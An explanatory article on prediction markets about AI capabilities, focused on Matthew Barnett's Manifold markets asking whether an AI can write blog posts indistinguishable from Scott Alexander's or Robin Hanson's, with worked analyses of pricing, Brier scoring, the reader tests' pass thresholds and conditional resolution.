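# Prediction markets on AI capabilities: imitating a named author, and how such questions are resolved

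## What is a prediction market on an AI capability?

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Because the payout is fixed, people can read the price of a contract as the probability of the event. Prospect's *Polymarket is America, America is Polymarket* (2026) describes an early example, the Iowa Political Stock Market, which economists at the University of Iowa set up for the 1988 US presidential election. Participants bought shares in George H. W. Bush or Michael Dukakis as the winner.

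Most betting on today's large prediction markets concerns sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices. A small share concerns artificial intelligence, including whether an AI system will have a given ability by a given date. Some of these markets are about whether an AI can write a blog post that readers cannot tell from the work of a named author. Matthew Barnett, a user of the website Manifold, created two of them, one on Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and one on Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson is also a theorist of prediction markets, and in 2000 he proposed using them to judge whether government policies deliver what they promise (Asterisk, 2026).

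### The contract and its price

A hypothetical contract pays $1 if, by 31 December 2027, an AI composes a crossword that experienced solvers rate as highly as one from a national newspaper, and nothing otherwise. A YES share costs 20 cents. A trader who has followed recent puzzle-writing systems puts the chance at 30%. If she buys, she gains 80 cents if the AI succeeds and loses 20 cents if it doesn't, so her expected profit is 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 10 cents a share. In general, the expected profit on a YES share is *q* − *p*, where *q* is the buyer's probability and *p* is the price in dollars. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10% can instead buy a NO share for 80 cents. It pays $1 if the AI doesn't succeed, so he values it at 90 cents.

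Her buying pushes the price up, and his pushes it down. If the price reaches 30 cents, she stops buying because she no longer expects a profit. According to Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, practitioners treat the price as an implied probability because anyone who thinks it too low has an incentive to buy, anyone who thinks it too high has an incentive to sell, and new information moves the price as traders act on it. Traders can also sell before the deadline. If the price rises to 35 cents next month, the woman who bought at 20 can sell and keep the difference.

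A prediction market's price gives only an approximate probability. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 66% chance that the AI company would be worth between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. A YES share cost 68.3 cents and a NO share 37.3 cents, so a pair certain to pay $1 cost $1.056. Buying YES made sense only for someone who put the chance above 68.3%, and buying NO only for someone who put it below 62.7%. The displayed 66% was roughly the middle of the range in which a person had no reason to buy either.

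The wait until a question resolves also distorts the price. Hanania's *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission* quotes an essay in which Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish point out that money in a prediction market cannot earn interest or be invested in shares. At 4% a year, a dollar due in two years is worth about 92 cents today, so a trader who could earn that rate elsewhere would not pay 95 cents even for a contract certain to pay out. This matters for AI questions with distant deadlines. When few people trade, a single modest bet can also move the price a long way.

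### Where people make these forecasts

Manifold runs on play money called mana, written Ṁ. New users receive Ṁ1,000, a winning share pays Ṁ1, and nobody can exchange mana for cash. Anyone can write a question. According to Manifold, that person also decides the outcome, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Manifold told its investors in March 2025 that it had shut down its cash-prize scheme, called sweepstakes, after disappointing use. By then it had three staff and said it aimed to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. The site still ran on mana in November 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423* announced that Manifold co-founder Stephen Grugett had since launched MNX, a separate real-money exchange where traders can bet on AI benchmarks and computing prices.

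Traders bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi has held a federal licence since 2020 and deals in US dollars. Polymarket runs two exchanges, an offshore one that accepts only a dollar-linked cryptocurrency and bars US residents, and a federally registered US one that opened in late 2025 (Sports Illustrated, *The Difference Between Kalshi vs Polymarket*, 2026). Both companies have grown very fast. Investors valued Kalshi at $40 billion in October 2026 and Polymarket at $21 billion in August (The Daily Upside, *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*).

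Their legal position is disputed. The federal government treats the contracts as financial derivatives, several states accuse the companies of illegal gambling, and courts have ruled for each side. On 4 December 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of derivatives, approved a rule that will limit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, categories that don't cover questions about what AI can do. The rule defines gaming as the game itself, such as a sports match, after the commission rejected a definition centred on gambling. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that Kalshi's general counsel expects the rule to help against the states.

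Questions about AI capabilities are a sideline on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Asterisk attributed roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume to sport, and found only dozens of markets tracking AI, with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which laboratory will have the top model on a certain date. The magazine judged these markets too poor to guide decisions. For instance, Kalshi's weekly question on the best AI is resolved using Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, not by scores on objective tasks. Kalshi and Polymarket also don't let users create their own markets, which probably explains why questions about one blogger's prose appeared on Manifold.

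In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) rejects the claim that these markets work only with real money at stake, citing an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago. Asterisk could not settle the matter with recent data because too few questions appeared on both play-money and real-money sites.

Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market, though it is often grouped with prediction markets. Its users enter probabilities instead of buying anything, and Metaculus combines the entries into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three people enter 20%, 30% and 90% on the same day, the result is 30%, however sure the third person is. On a market, that person could raise the price by betting a large sum. Metaculus staff alone decide how questions resolve. The site's current tournament runs until January 2027 with $5,000 in prizes, and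 AI programs compete there alongside people. In September 2026, an AI program won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### From an ability to a verdict

On any of these sites, a question about an AI capability needs to specify the ability, the deadline, the evidence that will count, and the judge. The written rules that set these out are called the resolution criteria, and the judge's decision is called the resolution. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters who read them differently are in effect answering different questions.

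Each part requires further decisions. For the crossword contract, someone has to specify how many solvers must take part, whether a human may tidy up the clues, and whether the AI gets one attempt or a hundred with the best one picked. The deadline might apply to the AI system, the test, or the publication of the results.

Questions about AI abilities are unusually hard to resolve because the evidence may not exist unless someone produces it. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* asks for questions with an objective answer and a source that settles it. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" is a weak question. It is better to ask whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. NASA will publish those data anyway, but no agency publishes a yearly finding on AI crosswords, so somebody has to recruit solvers, mix the AI's puzzles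 with human ones, collect the ratings and write up the result. The judge is unlikely to do this work. In a question-writing guide, Metaculus tells authors that its staff will normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

An AI having an ability, someone demonstrating it, and the judge accepting the demonstration are three different events, and the contract pays on the judge's acceptance. Suppose the crossword question resolves NO if nobody publishes a test in time. In a hypothetical case, there is an 80% chance that an AI has the ability by the deadline, a 30% chance that someone demonstrates it in a published test if one does, and an 85% chance that the judge accepts such a test. The chance of YES is 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 20%, so a fair price is 20 cents.

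Nobody can tell from that price alone whether AI will probably still be bad at crosswords. A price of 20 cents would also be fair if the chance of AI having the ability were only 24% and a test were certain to follow, because 0.24 × 1 × 0.85 is about 20%.

A question can also resolve YES when the AI lacks the ability, if the test is careless or the judge is lenient. Something similar happened with a Polymarket question on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which used maps from the Institute for the Study of War as its named source. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how an unapproved edit to the map showed the town as captured hours before the market ended. The question resolved YES, although the town had not fallen.

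A yes-or-no question can resolve YES, NO or N/A. A YES or NO resolution pays the holders of the matching shares, while N/A cancels the market. When this happens on Manifold, the site returns what people staked and takes back any profit they made by selling early, which can leave a trader with a negative balance. Only moderators and staff may resolve a Manifold market N/A, and Manifold tells authors not to write questions that rely on it. Metaculus cancels a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed.

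Cancellation also makes conditional markets possible. A conditional market pays out only if a stated condition is met, and otherwise resolves N/A. If nobody documents a test, Barnett's question on Alexander resolves NO, while his question on Hanson resolves N/A.

### Scoring the forecasts

Once questions have resolved, anyone can check the forecasts against the outcomes. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The base rate is the share of a group of questions that resolve YES. In a set of 1,189 Kalshi questions that Kota used, 488 resolved YES, a base rate of 41%.

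Calibration alone is a low bar. A forecaster who gave 41% for every question in that set would have perfect calibration and would have told nobody anything about which events were coming. The Brier score also rewards telling the events apart. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0, so 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25. The Brier skill score then compares that result with the score from always forecasting the base rate. Here are three made-up forecasts, of which one event happened, so that the base rate is one third:

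| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap if the forecast had been 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | YES | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.444 |
| 30% | NO | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | 0.111 |
| 10% | NO | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.111 |
| Average | | 0.047 | 0.222 |

The Brier score is 0.047, which gives a Brier skill score of 1 − 0.047/0.222, or about 0.79. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the base rate, and a negative score is worse than the base rate.

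Comparing a forecaster's score with that of the base rate matters most when one answer dominates. If only 10% of a group of questions resolve YES, someone who forecasts 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09. That is much better than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%, but their skill score is zero because they did no better than the base rate.

The Brier score squares the gaps so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, in which the score equals the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, but rejects it because it is not "proper", meaning that forecasters can improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points if she says 80%, but 0.80 if she says 100%. Under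 the Brier score, where lower is better, she expects 0.16 if she says 80% and 0.20 if she says 100%.

All these measures need many questions. In August 2026 Angie Nixon won a Florida primary in which Kalshi's traders had reportedly given her a 5% chance. HR News' *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) rightly notes that one such miss proves little, since an event at 5% should happen one time in twenty. Similarly, the resolution of a single market on whether an AI can pass for Scott Alexander cannot show whether the price beforehand was a good one.

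## What did the markets on imitating Scott Alexander and Robin Hanson require?

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He launched the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. Many of his posts are long reviews of books or research. In March 2020, for instance, he reviewed the studies on face masks and concluded, contrary to official American advice at the time, that masks probably protected people from COVID-19.

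Robin Hanson, whose blog is called Overcoming Bias, is known for explaining everyday behaviour as signalling and for the "Great Filter", his name for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. He also invented a formula that some prediction markets use to set prices.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the two markets, has worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He expects faster progress than some of his colleagues. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his median estimate was 10 to 15 years until US economic growth passes 5% a year, presumably because of AI, while his colleague Ege Erdil's was 30 to 35 years or more.

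### The written rules

Barnett used almost the same text for two Manifold markets, *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight* and *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing*. For either to resolve YES, someone had to publish, before 1 January 2026, a credible account of an AI-written post that had passed a test with readers.

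The post itself had to address a topic like those on the author's blog, with "a comparable level of depth and insight". It also had to copy the author's style, which Barnett described as tone and use of examples, plus humour for Alexander and analytical thinking for Hanson. It had to be longer than 3,000 words for Alexander and 2,000 for Hanson.

At least 30 readers familiar with the author then had to take part in one of the following tests. In each, the organisers would tell the readers its purpose and that it included AI writing, but not which post the AI wrote.

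- Test A: readers see the AI's post alongside up to four genuine ones and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the author wrote each. The AI's post needs an average of at least 75.
- Test B: readers see the same kind of set and pick out the post or posts that the author didn't write. The AI passes if at least 60% of readers fail to identify its post.
- Test C: readers see pairs, each with one AI post and one genuine post, and say which is genuine. The AI passes if at least 60% of readers "cannot correctly identify" its post "in at least 30% of the pairs".

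The AI had to pass only one test. The published account of the test had to include the AI's post, the number of participants, the procedure and a summary of the results. The account had to be published by the deadline, so a test run in December 2025 but written up in January 2026 would not have counted.

Barnett also kept the right to decide whether a test was "fair and well-designed", so a good result was necessary for YES but might not have been sufficient. A second version of the Hanson question on Manifold has the same rules and a deadline of 1 January 2030.

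### How a perfect imitation would score in Test A

The pass marks seem to measure how good the imitation is. One way to check this is to work out whether a perfect imitation by an AI, a post that readers could not tell from the real ones, would pass.

In Test A, a reader sees *k* posts and knows that one of them is fake. If she can't tell them apart, she should give each post a (*k* − 1)/*k* chance of being genuine, which is a rating of 100(*k* − 1)/*k* on the scale from 0 to 100. That rating is 50 with two posts (the AI's and a real one), 75 with four and 80 with five.

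A perfect imitation therefore fails if the organiser uses only one or two genuine posts. With three, its expected average is exactly the pass mark of 75, and because real ratings vary, the actual average would fall below that about half the time. Its expected average exceeds 75 only with four genuine posts, the most that Barnett allowed.

Even then, a couple of very low ratings can make the AI fail. A reader who is certain she has spotted the fake rates it 0. If one reader in 30 does this and the other 29 rate it 80, the average is 77.3. If two readers do it, the average drops to 74.7, which is too low to pass.

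This calculation assumes that readers are calibrated and that each reader's ratings are consistent with one another. With one fake among five posts, a reader's five ratings should add up to 400, but the rules don't require readers to check the sum. A commenter on the 2030 version of the Hanson market described how raters could give all of Hanson's essays 100 and the AI's post something in the 80s. The AI would then pass even though the raters had told it from Hanson every time.

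The opposite error is also possible. Readers who know the set contains a fake might become suspicious of every post and give all five a 60. The AI's post would then fail despite scoring as well as Hanson's own. Both errors can occur because the pass mark is a fixed number, when the informative figure is the gap between the AI's rating and those of the genuine posts. A commenter on Manifold asked Barnett to measure the suspicion separately by giving some readers only genuine Hanson articles and telling them that an AI had written one.

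### How it would score in Test B

In Test B, suppose that each reader names one post as the fake. If the imitation is perfect, she is guessing, and she misses the AI's post with probability *p* = (*k* − 1)/*k*. With 30 readers, at least 18 have to miss it. The chance that exactly *m* of them do is

C(30, *m*) × *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(30 − *m*),

where C(30, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* readers out of 30. Adding this up from *m* = 18 to *m* = 30 gives the chance of passing.

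The case of two posts is the easiest to follow. Each guess is a coin toss, so all 2^30 patterns of right and wrong answers, about 1.07 billion, are equally likely. In about 194 million of them 18 or more readers are wrong, which makes the chance of passing 18%. The other cases are as follows:

| Posts shown, including the AI's | Test A: expected rating of a perfect imitation (75 needed) | Test B: readers expected to miss it (60% needed) | Test B: chance of passing with 30 readers |
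|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 67 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 75 | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 80 | 80% | over 99% |

A perfect imitation could be almost certain to fail or almost certain to pass, depending on the number of posts, which Barnett left to the organiser. With two posts, the AI's post has to seem *more* like Alexander's work than Alexander's own post does, because random guessing produces only 50% misses. Recruiting more readers, which normally improves an experiment, makes the result depend even more on the number of posts, because luck matters less in a larger group. With 100 readers, the chance of passing drops from 18% to about 3% if there are two posts, and rises from 83% to about 93% if there are three.

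An imperfect imitation can also pass when there are five posts. If each reader has a 25% chance of spotting the imitation and otherwise guesses at random, she names the AI's post with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the AI still passes about 58% of the time.

These figures assume that the readers guess independently, but they will all read the same posts and may share a hunch. In the extreme case, they all suspect the same post, and a perfect imitation passes unless that post is the AI's. Its chance of passing is then 50% with two posts and 80% with five, which is higher than with independent guessing for two posts but lower for five.

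The wording also lets readers name more than one post, since they have to identify "which post(s)" are not genuine. Barnett didn't specify how to count a reader who names two out of five. If the answer counts as correct whenever it includes the AI's post, a reader who guesses will be correct 40% of the time, and a perfect imitation's chance of passing falls from over 99% to about 58%. If the reader has to name only the AI's post, naming two is always incorrect, and the AI passes automatically if everybody does so.

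### The ambiguity in Test C

People could reasonably disagree about how the two percentages in Test C fit together. The most natural reading is probably that at least 60% of readers must be wrong on at least 30% of the pairs. With ten pairs and 30 readers, at least 18 readers would have to make three or more mistakes.

That is a low bar. Suppose readers pick the genuine post correctly 70% of the time, so that the number of mistakes each makes in ten pairs follows a binomial distribution with a 30% chance of error. The chances of making no mistakes, one mistake and two mistakes are

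0.7^10 = 0.028,

10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 = 0.121,

45 × 0.3² × 0.7^8 = 0.233.

These add up to 0.383, so about 62% of readers make three or more mistakes. The AI barely passes on average, and with 30 readers it has about a 65% chance of passing. But few people would call a post "indistinguishable" from Alexander's if his readers could pick out the real one seven times in ten.

There are two other ways to read the sentence. Someone could go pair by pair and require that in at least three of the ten pairs, at least 60% of readers choose wrongly. Or someone could take "cannot correctly identify ... in at least 30% of the pairs" to mean that the reader gets fewer than 30% of the pairs right. The chances of passing, with ten pairs and 30 readers who answer independently, differ enormously:

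| What has to happen for the AI to pass | Perfect imitation | Imitation that readers detect 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% of readers are wrong in three or more pairs | over 99% | about 65% |
| In three or more pairs, at least 60% of readers are wrong | about 27% | practically zero |
| At least 60% of readers are right in fewer than three pairs | practically zero | practically zero |

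The 27% comes from the earlier result for two posts. If readers guess at random, each pair has an 18% chance of fooling 18 or more of them, so the chance of this happening in at least three of ten pairs is about 27%. Barnett can hardly have meant the interpretation in the last row, because a perfect imitation would leave readers right about half the time, and only about 5% of them would be right in fewer than three pairs. The other two interpretations are both defensible, and a trader could not have known which one Barnett would apply.

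The result also depends on the number of pairs, which Barnett didn't specify. Thirty percent of three pairs is 0.9, so one mistake is enough, but 30% of four pairs is 1.2, so a reader must make two. If readers detect an imitation 70% of the time, about 66% of them will make enough mistakes with three pairs and only 35% with four. The imitation would probably pass the shorter test and almost certainly fail the longer one. With a single pair, Test C is the same as Test B with two posts, and a perfect imitation again has an 18% chance of passing.

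Reading time would have given an organiser a reason to keep the number of posts small. Ten pairs of 3,000-word posts come to 60,000 words, which take four hours to read at 250 words a minute. Test B with five posts takes about an hour.

The result also depends on whether readers are equally good at the task. An average of 70% correct could come from a group in which 40% of readers are always right and 60% always guess. About 95% of the guessers, or 57% of all readers, will make three or more mistakes in ten pairs. That group is slightly more likely than not to fail an AI that a uniform group with the same average would pass.

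### One pass was enough

The three tests differ in difficulty. This comparison again assumes that readers either see through the imitation or guess. With five posts, an AI can pass Test A only if no more than about 6% of readers see through it. In Test B, it has a little better than even odds of passing if 25% do. In Test C, with ten pairs and the most natural reading, it can still pass if readers see through it in about 40% of the pairs, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 gives the 70% accuracy used above.

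Success in any one test was enough, so a person who wanted a YES would have chosen Test C, while someone hoping the AI would fail could have chosen Test B with two posts. The rules also set no limit on the number of attempts. If five separate groups of 30 readers each took the two-post version of Test B, a perfect imitation would have a 63% chance of passing at least once, compared with 18% with one group.

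Barnett's discretion over fairness was the safeguard against this, because he could have rejected a result that someone got by trying repeatedly or by picking a lenient format. But it also meant that traders had to forecast how Barnett would judge a hypothetical experiment, as well as how good AI prose would be.

### Style and insight

All three tests measure whether readers can tell who wrote a post. The rules for both markets also require the post to have comparable depth and insight, which the Alexander market's title mentions too. Barnett did not describe a way to check this.

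Readers who have followed Alexander for years know his arguments as well as his jokes, so the tests could plausibly catch shallow reasoning in a crude imitation. They are much less likely to catch it in a good one. Alexander's post on face masks was valuable because he had read the studies and drawn a sound conclusion from them. A volunteer with an hour to read five long posts will notice a missing joke or a clumsy transition, but she won't look up the studies, so an AI could misread half of them and still fool her. It could also make a better argument than Alexander would have made and be caught because it used a phrase he never uses.

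In *Writing For The AIs*, Alexander says that when he tried to get AI systems to copy him, the results had all the quirks he dislikes most in his own prose and no higher purpose. His dislike of the quirks is weak evidence that the imitations were bad, since he thinks every writer probably loathes his own style, and an accurate copy might annoy him more than a poor one. His complaint about purpose is more relevant. He says he puts up with his style because he has useful things to say, and he thinks a superintelligence should use whatever is good in the things his style points at and drop the rest.

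A 2025 discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *When will LLMs become human level bloggers*, was about the same gap. The author asked why AI systems that were already strong at mathematics and programming weren't writing posts that people wanted to read. One commenter replied that a good post requires "original seeing", in which the writer first goes and finds something out, and that the AI systems of the time had nothing to say. The commenter saw no reason in principle why an AI couldn't do this. Another commenter disagreed with the premise and said he often preferred an AI's answer to a LessWrong summary where the two competed.

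Academic work on imitation also tends to treat the two separately. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) suggests that language models can reproduce the surface patterns of an author's writing but are more limited in deeper choices, such as how themes fit together. In the blind study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to judge literary imitations separately on faithfulness to the author's style and on quality of writing. When AI systems worked from prompts alone, general readers had no clear preference on style between the AI's excerpts and those of trained human writers, but they preferred the AI's excerpts on quality.

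Even a question about quality doesn't test insight if somebody else supplies the ideas. Chakrabarty and his colleagues gave the human writers and the AI systems detailed instructions about content. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania told the AI which arguments to make about a Senate primary before asking for an article in his style.

A market can test ideas directly. In Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, the creator planned to recruit three judges with some training in philosophy. Each would read short summaries of three ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one idea from an AI, and rank the four by how impressive they were. The AI didn't have to imitate anyone's prose style. The creator acknowledged that with three judges the result would be noisy, but a high ranking would at least reflect the judges' opinion of the idea.

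Barnett could have taken a passed test as sufficient proof of depth and insight, in which case the market was about style. If he instead judged those qualities separately, an AI might have fooled 30 readers and still failed because he found its post shallow.

### How much a human may help

The rules require that "an AI has generated" the post. They don't limit the length of the prompt or the number of drafts the AI can write, and they don't prohibit a person from choosing the best one.

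Choosing among drafts makes a large difference. If only one draft in twenty is good enough to pass and the AI writes fifty, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Somebody who knows Alexander's writing still has to find that draft, so readers are partly judging that person's taste. An experiment by Köbis and Mossink, cited in *LLM or Human?* (2026), provides some evidence that selection matters in practice. People's ability to detect AI work depended on whether someone had pre-selected it or drawn it at random.

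Prompts raise a similar problem. A comment on the Manifold market for 2030 asked how to divide the credit if a creative prompt produces the winning essay. A prompt could range from a single line asking for a post in Hanson's style to a thesis, evidence, an outline and a list of his verbal habits, supplied by someone who has studied him for years. In the second case, the AI only turns the material into sentences. Both posts would satisfy the literal rule, but only the one written from a single line would show that the AI can come up with a Hanson-like idea.

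The creator of the philosophy market announced that he would choose the AI's ideas to give it the best chance of success. One trader on Manifold still worried that whoever picked the encyclopedia entries for comparison could pick dull ones. The same concern applies to the Alexander and Hanson markets. An organiser could make the AI's job easier by choosing four of Alexander's weaker or less typical posts for comparison, since the only restriction in the rules for Tests A and B is a maximum of four.

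Barnett's rules do not mention copying, so he would have had to rule on it as a matter of fairness. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six AI models imitate the writers of Amazon reviews and used software to measure how close they came. The model that scored best reused sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than human authors repeat themselves. A post that an AI assembled from Alexander's own sentences might also do well with readers, unless they recognised the sentences.

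### Readers who have seen the real posts

Barnett required readers who knew the author's writing, because somebody who has never read Alexander can't tell whether a post resembles his work. But such readers have probably read the genuine posts in the test, and can then find the fake by elimination, without noticing anything about its style or ideas.

Suppose that Test B uses five posts, four genuine and one a perfect imitation by an AI, and that each reader has a chance *r* of remembering any given genuine post. She rules out the posts she remembers and guesses among the rest. If she remembers two of the four, she is guessing among three. Averaged over the number of posts she might remember, her chance of naming the AI's post is (1 − *r*^5)/(5(1 − *r*)).

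If she remembers none of the posts, this gives 20%, as before. If she has a 50% chance of remembering each post, it gives 39%, and the AI's chance of passing with 30 readers falls from over 99% to about 63%. For devoted readers who remember 80% of the posts, it gives 67%, and a perfect imitation has less than a 1% chance of passing. A reader who can search the web during the test doesn't need to remember the posts.

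Barnett saw the problem and suggested two remedies, though he didn't require either. The author could set aside some unpublished drafts to serve as the genuine posts. Or about a hundred selected readers could avoid the blog for a month before taking part, and that month's posts would serve as the genuine ones.

Unpublished drafts solve the problem of memory, but they may not be typical of the author. Writers sometimes leave a draft unpublished because it isn't very good, and gaps or rough passages in an unfinished draft might make a polished AI post look better or more suspicious. The author could avoid this by finishing the drafts and delaying publication, but for Test C with ten pairs, he might have to hold back ten long posts.

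Asking readers to skip the author's new posts for a month gives a fairer sample, since the author considered those posts ready. But his readers tend to follow other people who discuss his work, and someone who hears that Alexander has just written about a certain drug has a strong clue when a post about it appears in the test. The organiser would have to ask what each reader had heard and discard some of the answers, while keeping at least 30 readers. Using drafts would avoid this problem, but Alexander or Hanson would have to agree to supply them.

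## What does the condition "if tested" change?

Both of Barnett's markets could resolve YES only if there was a qualifying test, meaning a documented reader experiment that met his rules. The markets differed in what happened if nobody ran such a test.

| What happens before the deadline | Alexander market | Hanson market |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody documents a test that the AI passes | YES | YES |
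| Somebody documents a test, but the AI never passes one | NO | NO |
| Nobody documents a test | NO | N/A |

On 12 July 2025, Manifold showed a 10% chance of YES on the Alexander market, which had 334 traders, and an 81% chance on the Hanson market, which had 25. The last row of the table could explain the whole gap, even if traders thought an AI would imitate both men equally well.

### How the two prices fit together

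The Alexander market resolves YES only if somebody documents a test and the AI passes it. The chance of both is

P(YES) = P(test) × P(pass given test).

If somebody documents a test in 120 of 1,000 possible versions of the rest of 2025, and the AI passes in 81% of those, the market resolves YES in 97 of the 1,000, or about 10%.

The price of the Hanson market estimates only the chance that an AI would pass if tested, because Manifold returns everyone's stake if there is no test. If an AI was as likely to pass as Alexander as it was to pass as Hanson, the two prices are consistent with a 12% chance of a test (0.10/0.81). Traders would then have been fairly confident that an AI would pass if tested, and even more confident that no test would take place.

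The 12% is only an illustration. The Hanson price is about a different author, whose imitation had to exceed 2,000 words instead of 3,000 and didn't need to be funny. It also came from far less trading, about Ṁ5,000 compared with Ṁ130,000 on the Alexander market. If an AI had a 50% chance of passing as Alexander if tested, the same 10% price implies a 20% chance of a test. If it had a 30% chance of passing, the price implies a 33% chance of a test. The Alexander price alone shows only that the chance of a test was at least 10%, if the price was right, since an AI can't pass without being tested.

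The two prices should also behave differently if the deadline approaches without a test: the Alexander price should fall, while the Hanson price should stay the same. Suppose that in July there was a 12% chance of a test by the end of the year, and that a test was equally likely to appear on any day. If none had appeared by 1 October, the chance of one in the remaining three months would be about 6.5%, and a fair price for the Alexander market would be about 5%. By 1 December it would be about 2%. The price would have fallen from 10% to 2% only because time had passed, though somebody watching it might think that traders had lost faith in AI writing.

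### Why the conditional price should equal the chance of passing

Let *t* be the chance of a test, *s* the chance that the AI passes if there is one, and *c* the price of a YES share in a conditional market. A buyer gains 1 − *c* if the AI passes, loses *c* if it fails, and gets her money back if there is no test. Her expected profit is

*t* × *s* × (1 − *c*) − *t* × (1 − *s*) × *c* + (1 − *t*) × 0 = *t*(*s* − *c*).

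This is positive whenever *s* is greater than *c*, however small *t* is. A buyer of NO expects a profit of *t*(*c* − *s*), which is positive whenever *s* is less than *c*. Traders who want to make money should therefore push the price towards *s*, the chance of passing given a test, even if they disagree about how likely a test is.

A market can give the same number without refunds. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson uses the example of a war that might follow a troop movement. One contract pays $1 if the troops move and war follows, and another pays $1 if the troops move. Dividing the first price by the second gives the chance of war if the troops move. The Alexander market was like the first contract. If Manifold had also had a market on whether anyone would document a test on Alexander, dividing the Alexander market's price by that market's price would have given the chance of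 passing if tested, with no need to borrow a figure from Hanson.

### Why traders may leave a wrong price alone

The factor *t* affects the size of the expected profit, but not which side of the bet is profitable. Suppose a trader is sure that the Hanson market should be at 91% instead of 81%. She expects to make Ṁ0.10 per share if a test is certain, but only Ṁ0.012 if there is a 12% chance of a test, and her mana is tied up in the meantime.

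This can leave a wide range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct. Suppose a conditional market has a year to run and a 12% chance of a test, and its traders could earn 4% on their mana in other markets. At a price of 50%, buying YES is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance of passing above 67%, and buying NO only for someone who puts it below 33%. At a price of 81%, buying YES isn't worthwhile even for someone certain that the AI would pass, because the expected return is 0.12 × 0.19/0.81, or 2.8%. Buying NO is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance below about 75%.

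A Manifold newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), makes this point with a market on war with Venezuela by 2030 if a certain candidate wins an election. The market is at 50%, a trader thinks it should be at 80%, and there is an even chance that the candidate loses and the trader's money is refunded. The newsletter concludes that the trader would do better with a savings account paying 4%, but this seems wrong on its own figures. A 50-cent share would be worth 65 cents on average (80 cents half the time and a 50-cent refund otherwise), while 50 cents in the bank would grow to about 58 cents in four years. If the condition had only a 12% chance of being met, the share would be worth less than 54 cents, and the savings account would return more.

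The LessWrong discussion *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets* includes the advice never to cite a conditional market whose condition is unlikely. That is probably too strong, since some people bet for fun or reputation and will correct a price even when they stand to gain almost no money. But the advice is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 81%.

### What a later deadline does

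A later deadline can't make an unconditional event less likely. An AI that passes a test before 2026 has also passed one before 2030, so the chance for 2030 must be at least as high, and it should be higher because there are four more years in which to run a test. Traders could profit if the market with the later deadline were priced lower. If YES on a 2030 version of the Alexander market cost 8 cents while NO on the original cost 90, a trader could buy one of each for 98 cents and be sure to get back at least a dollar.

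In a conditional market, a later deadline can raise or lower the probability of passing given a test. That probability is the chance of a documented pass divided by the chance of a documented test, and a later deadline raises both.

In March 2025, the 2030 version of the Hanson market on Manifold stood at 76%, five points below the July price of the version with the earlier deadline. Both prices could be right if, for example, the chance of a test is 12% by 2026 and 50% by 2030. The chance of a documented pass would then rise from 0.12 × 0.81, or about 10%, to 0.50 × 0.76, or 38%, even though the conditional price is lower. For these figures to hold, an AI would have to pass in about 74% of cases where the first test comes after 2025.

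The five-point difference probably means very little. The prices are four months apart, and the 2030 market had only 24 traders and Ṁ571 in bets, so one person could have moved it a long way. If traders do expect later AI systems to do worse, one possible reason is that readers get better at recognising AI prose, and another is that more careful people run the later tests.

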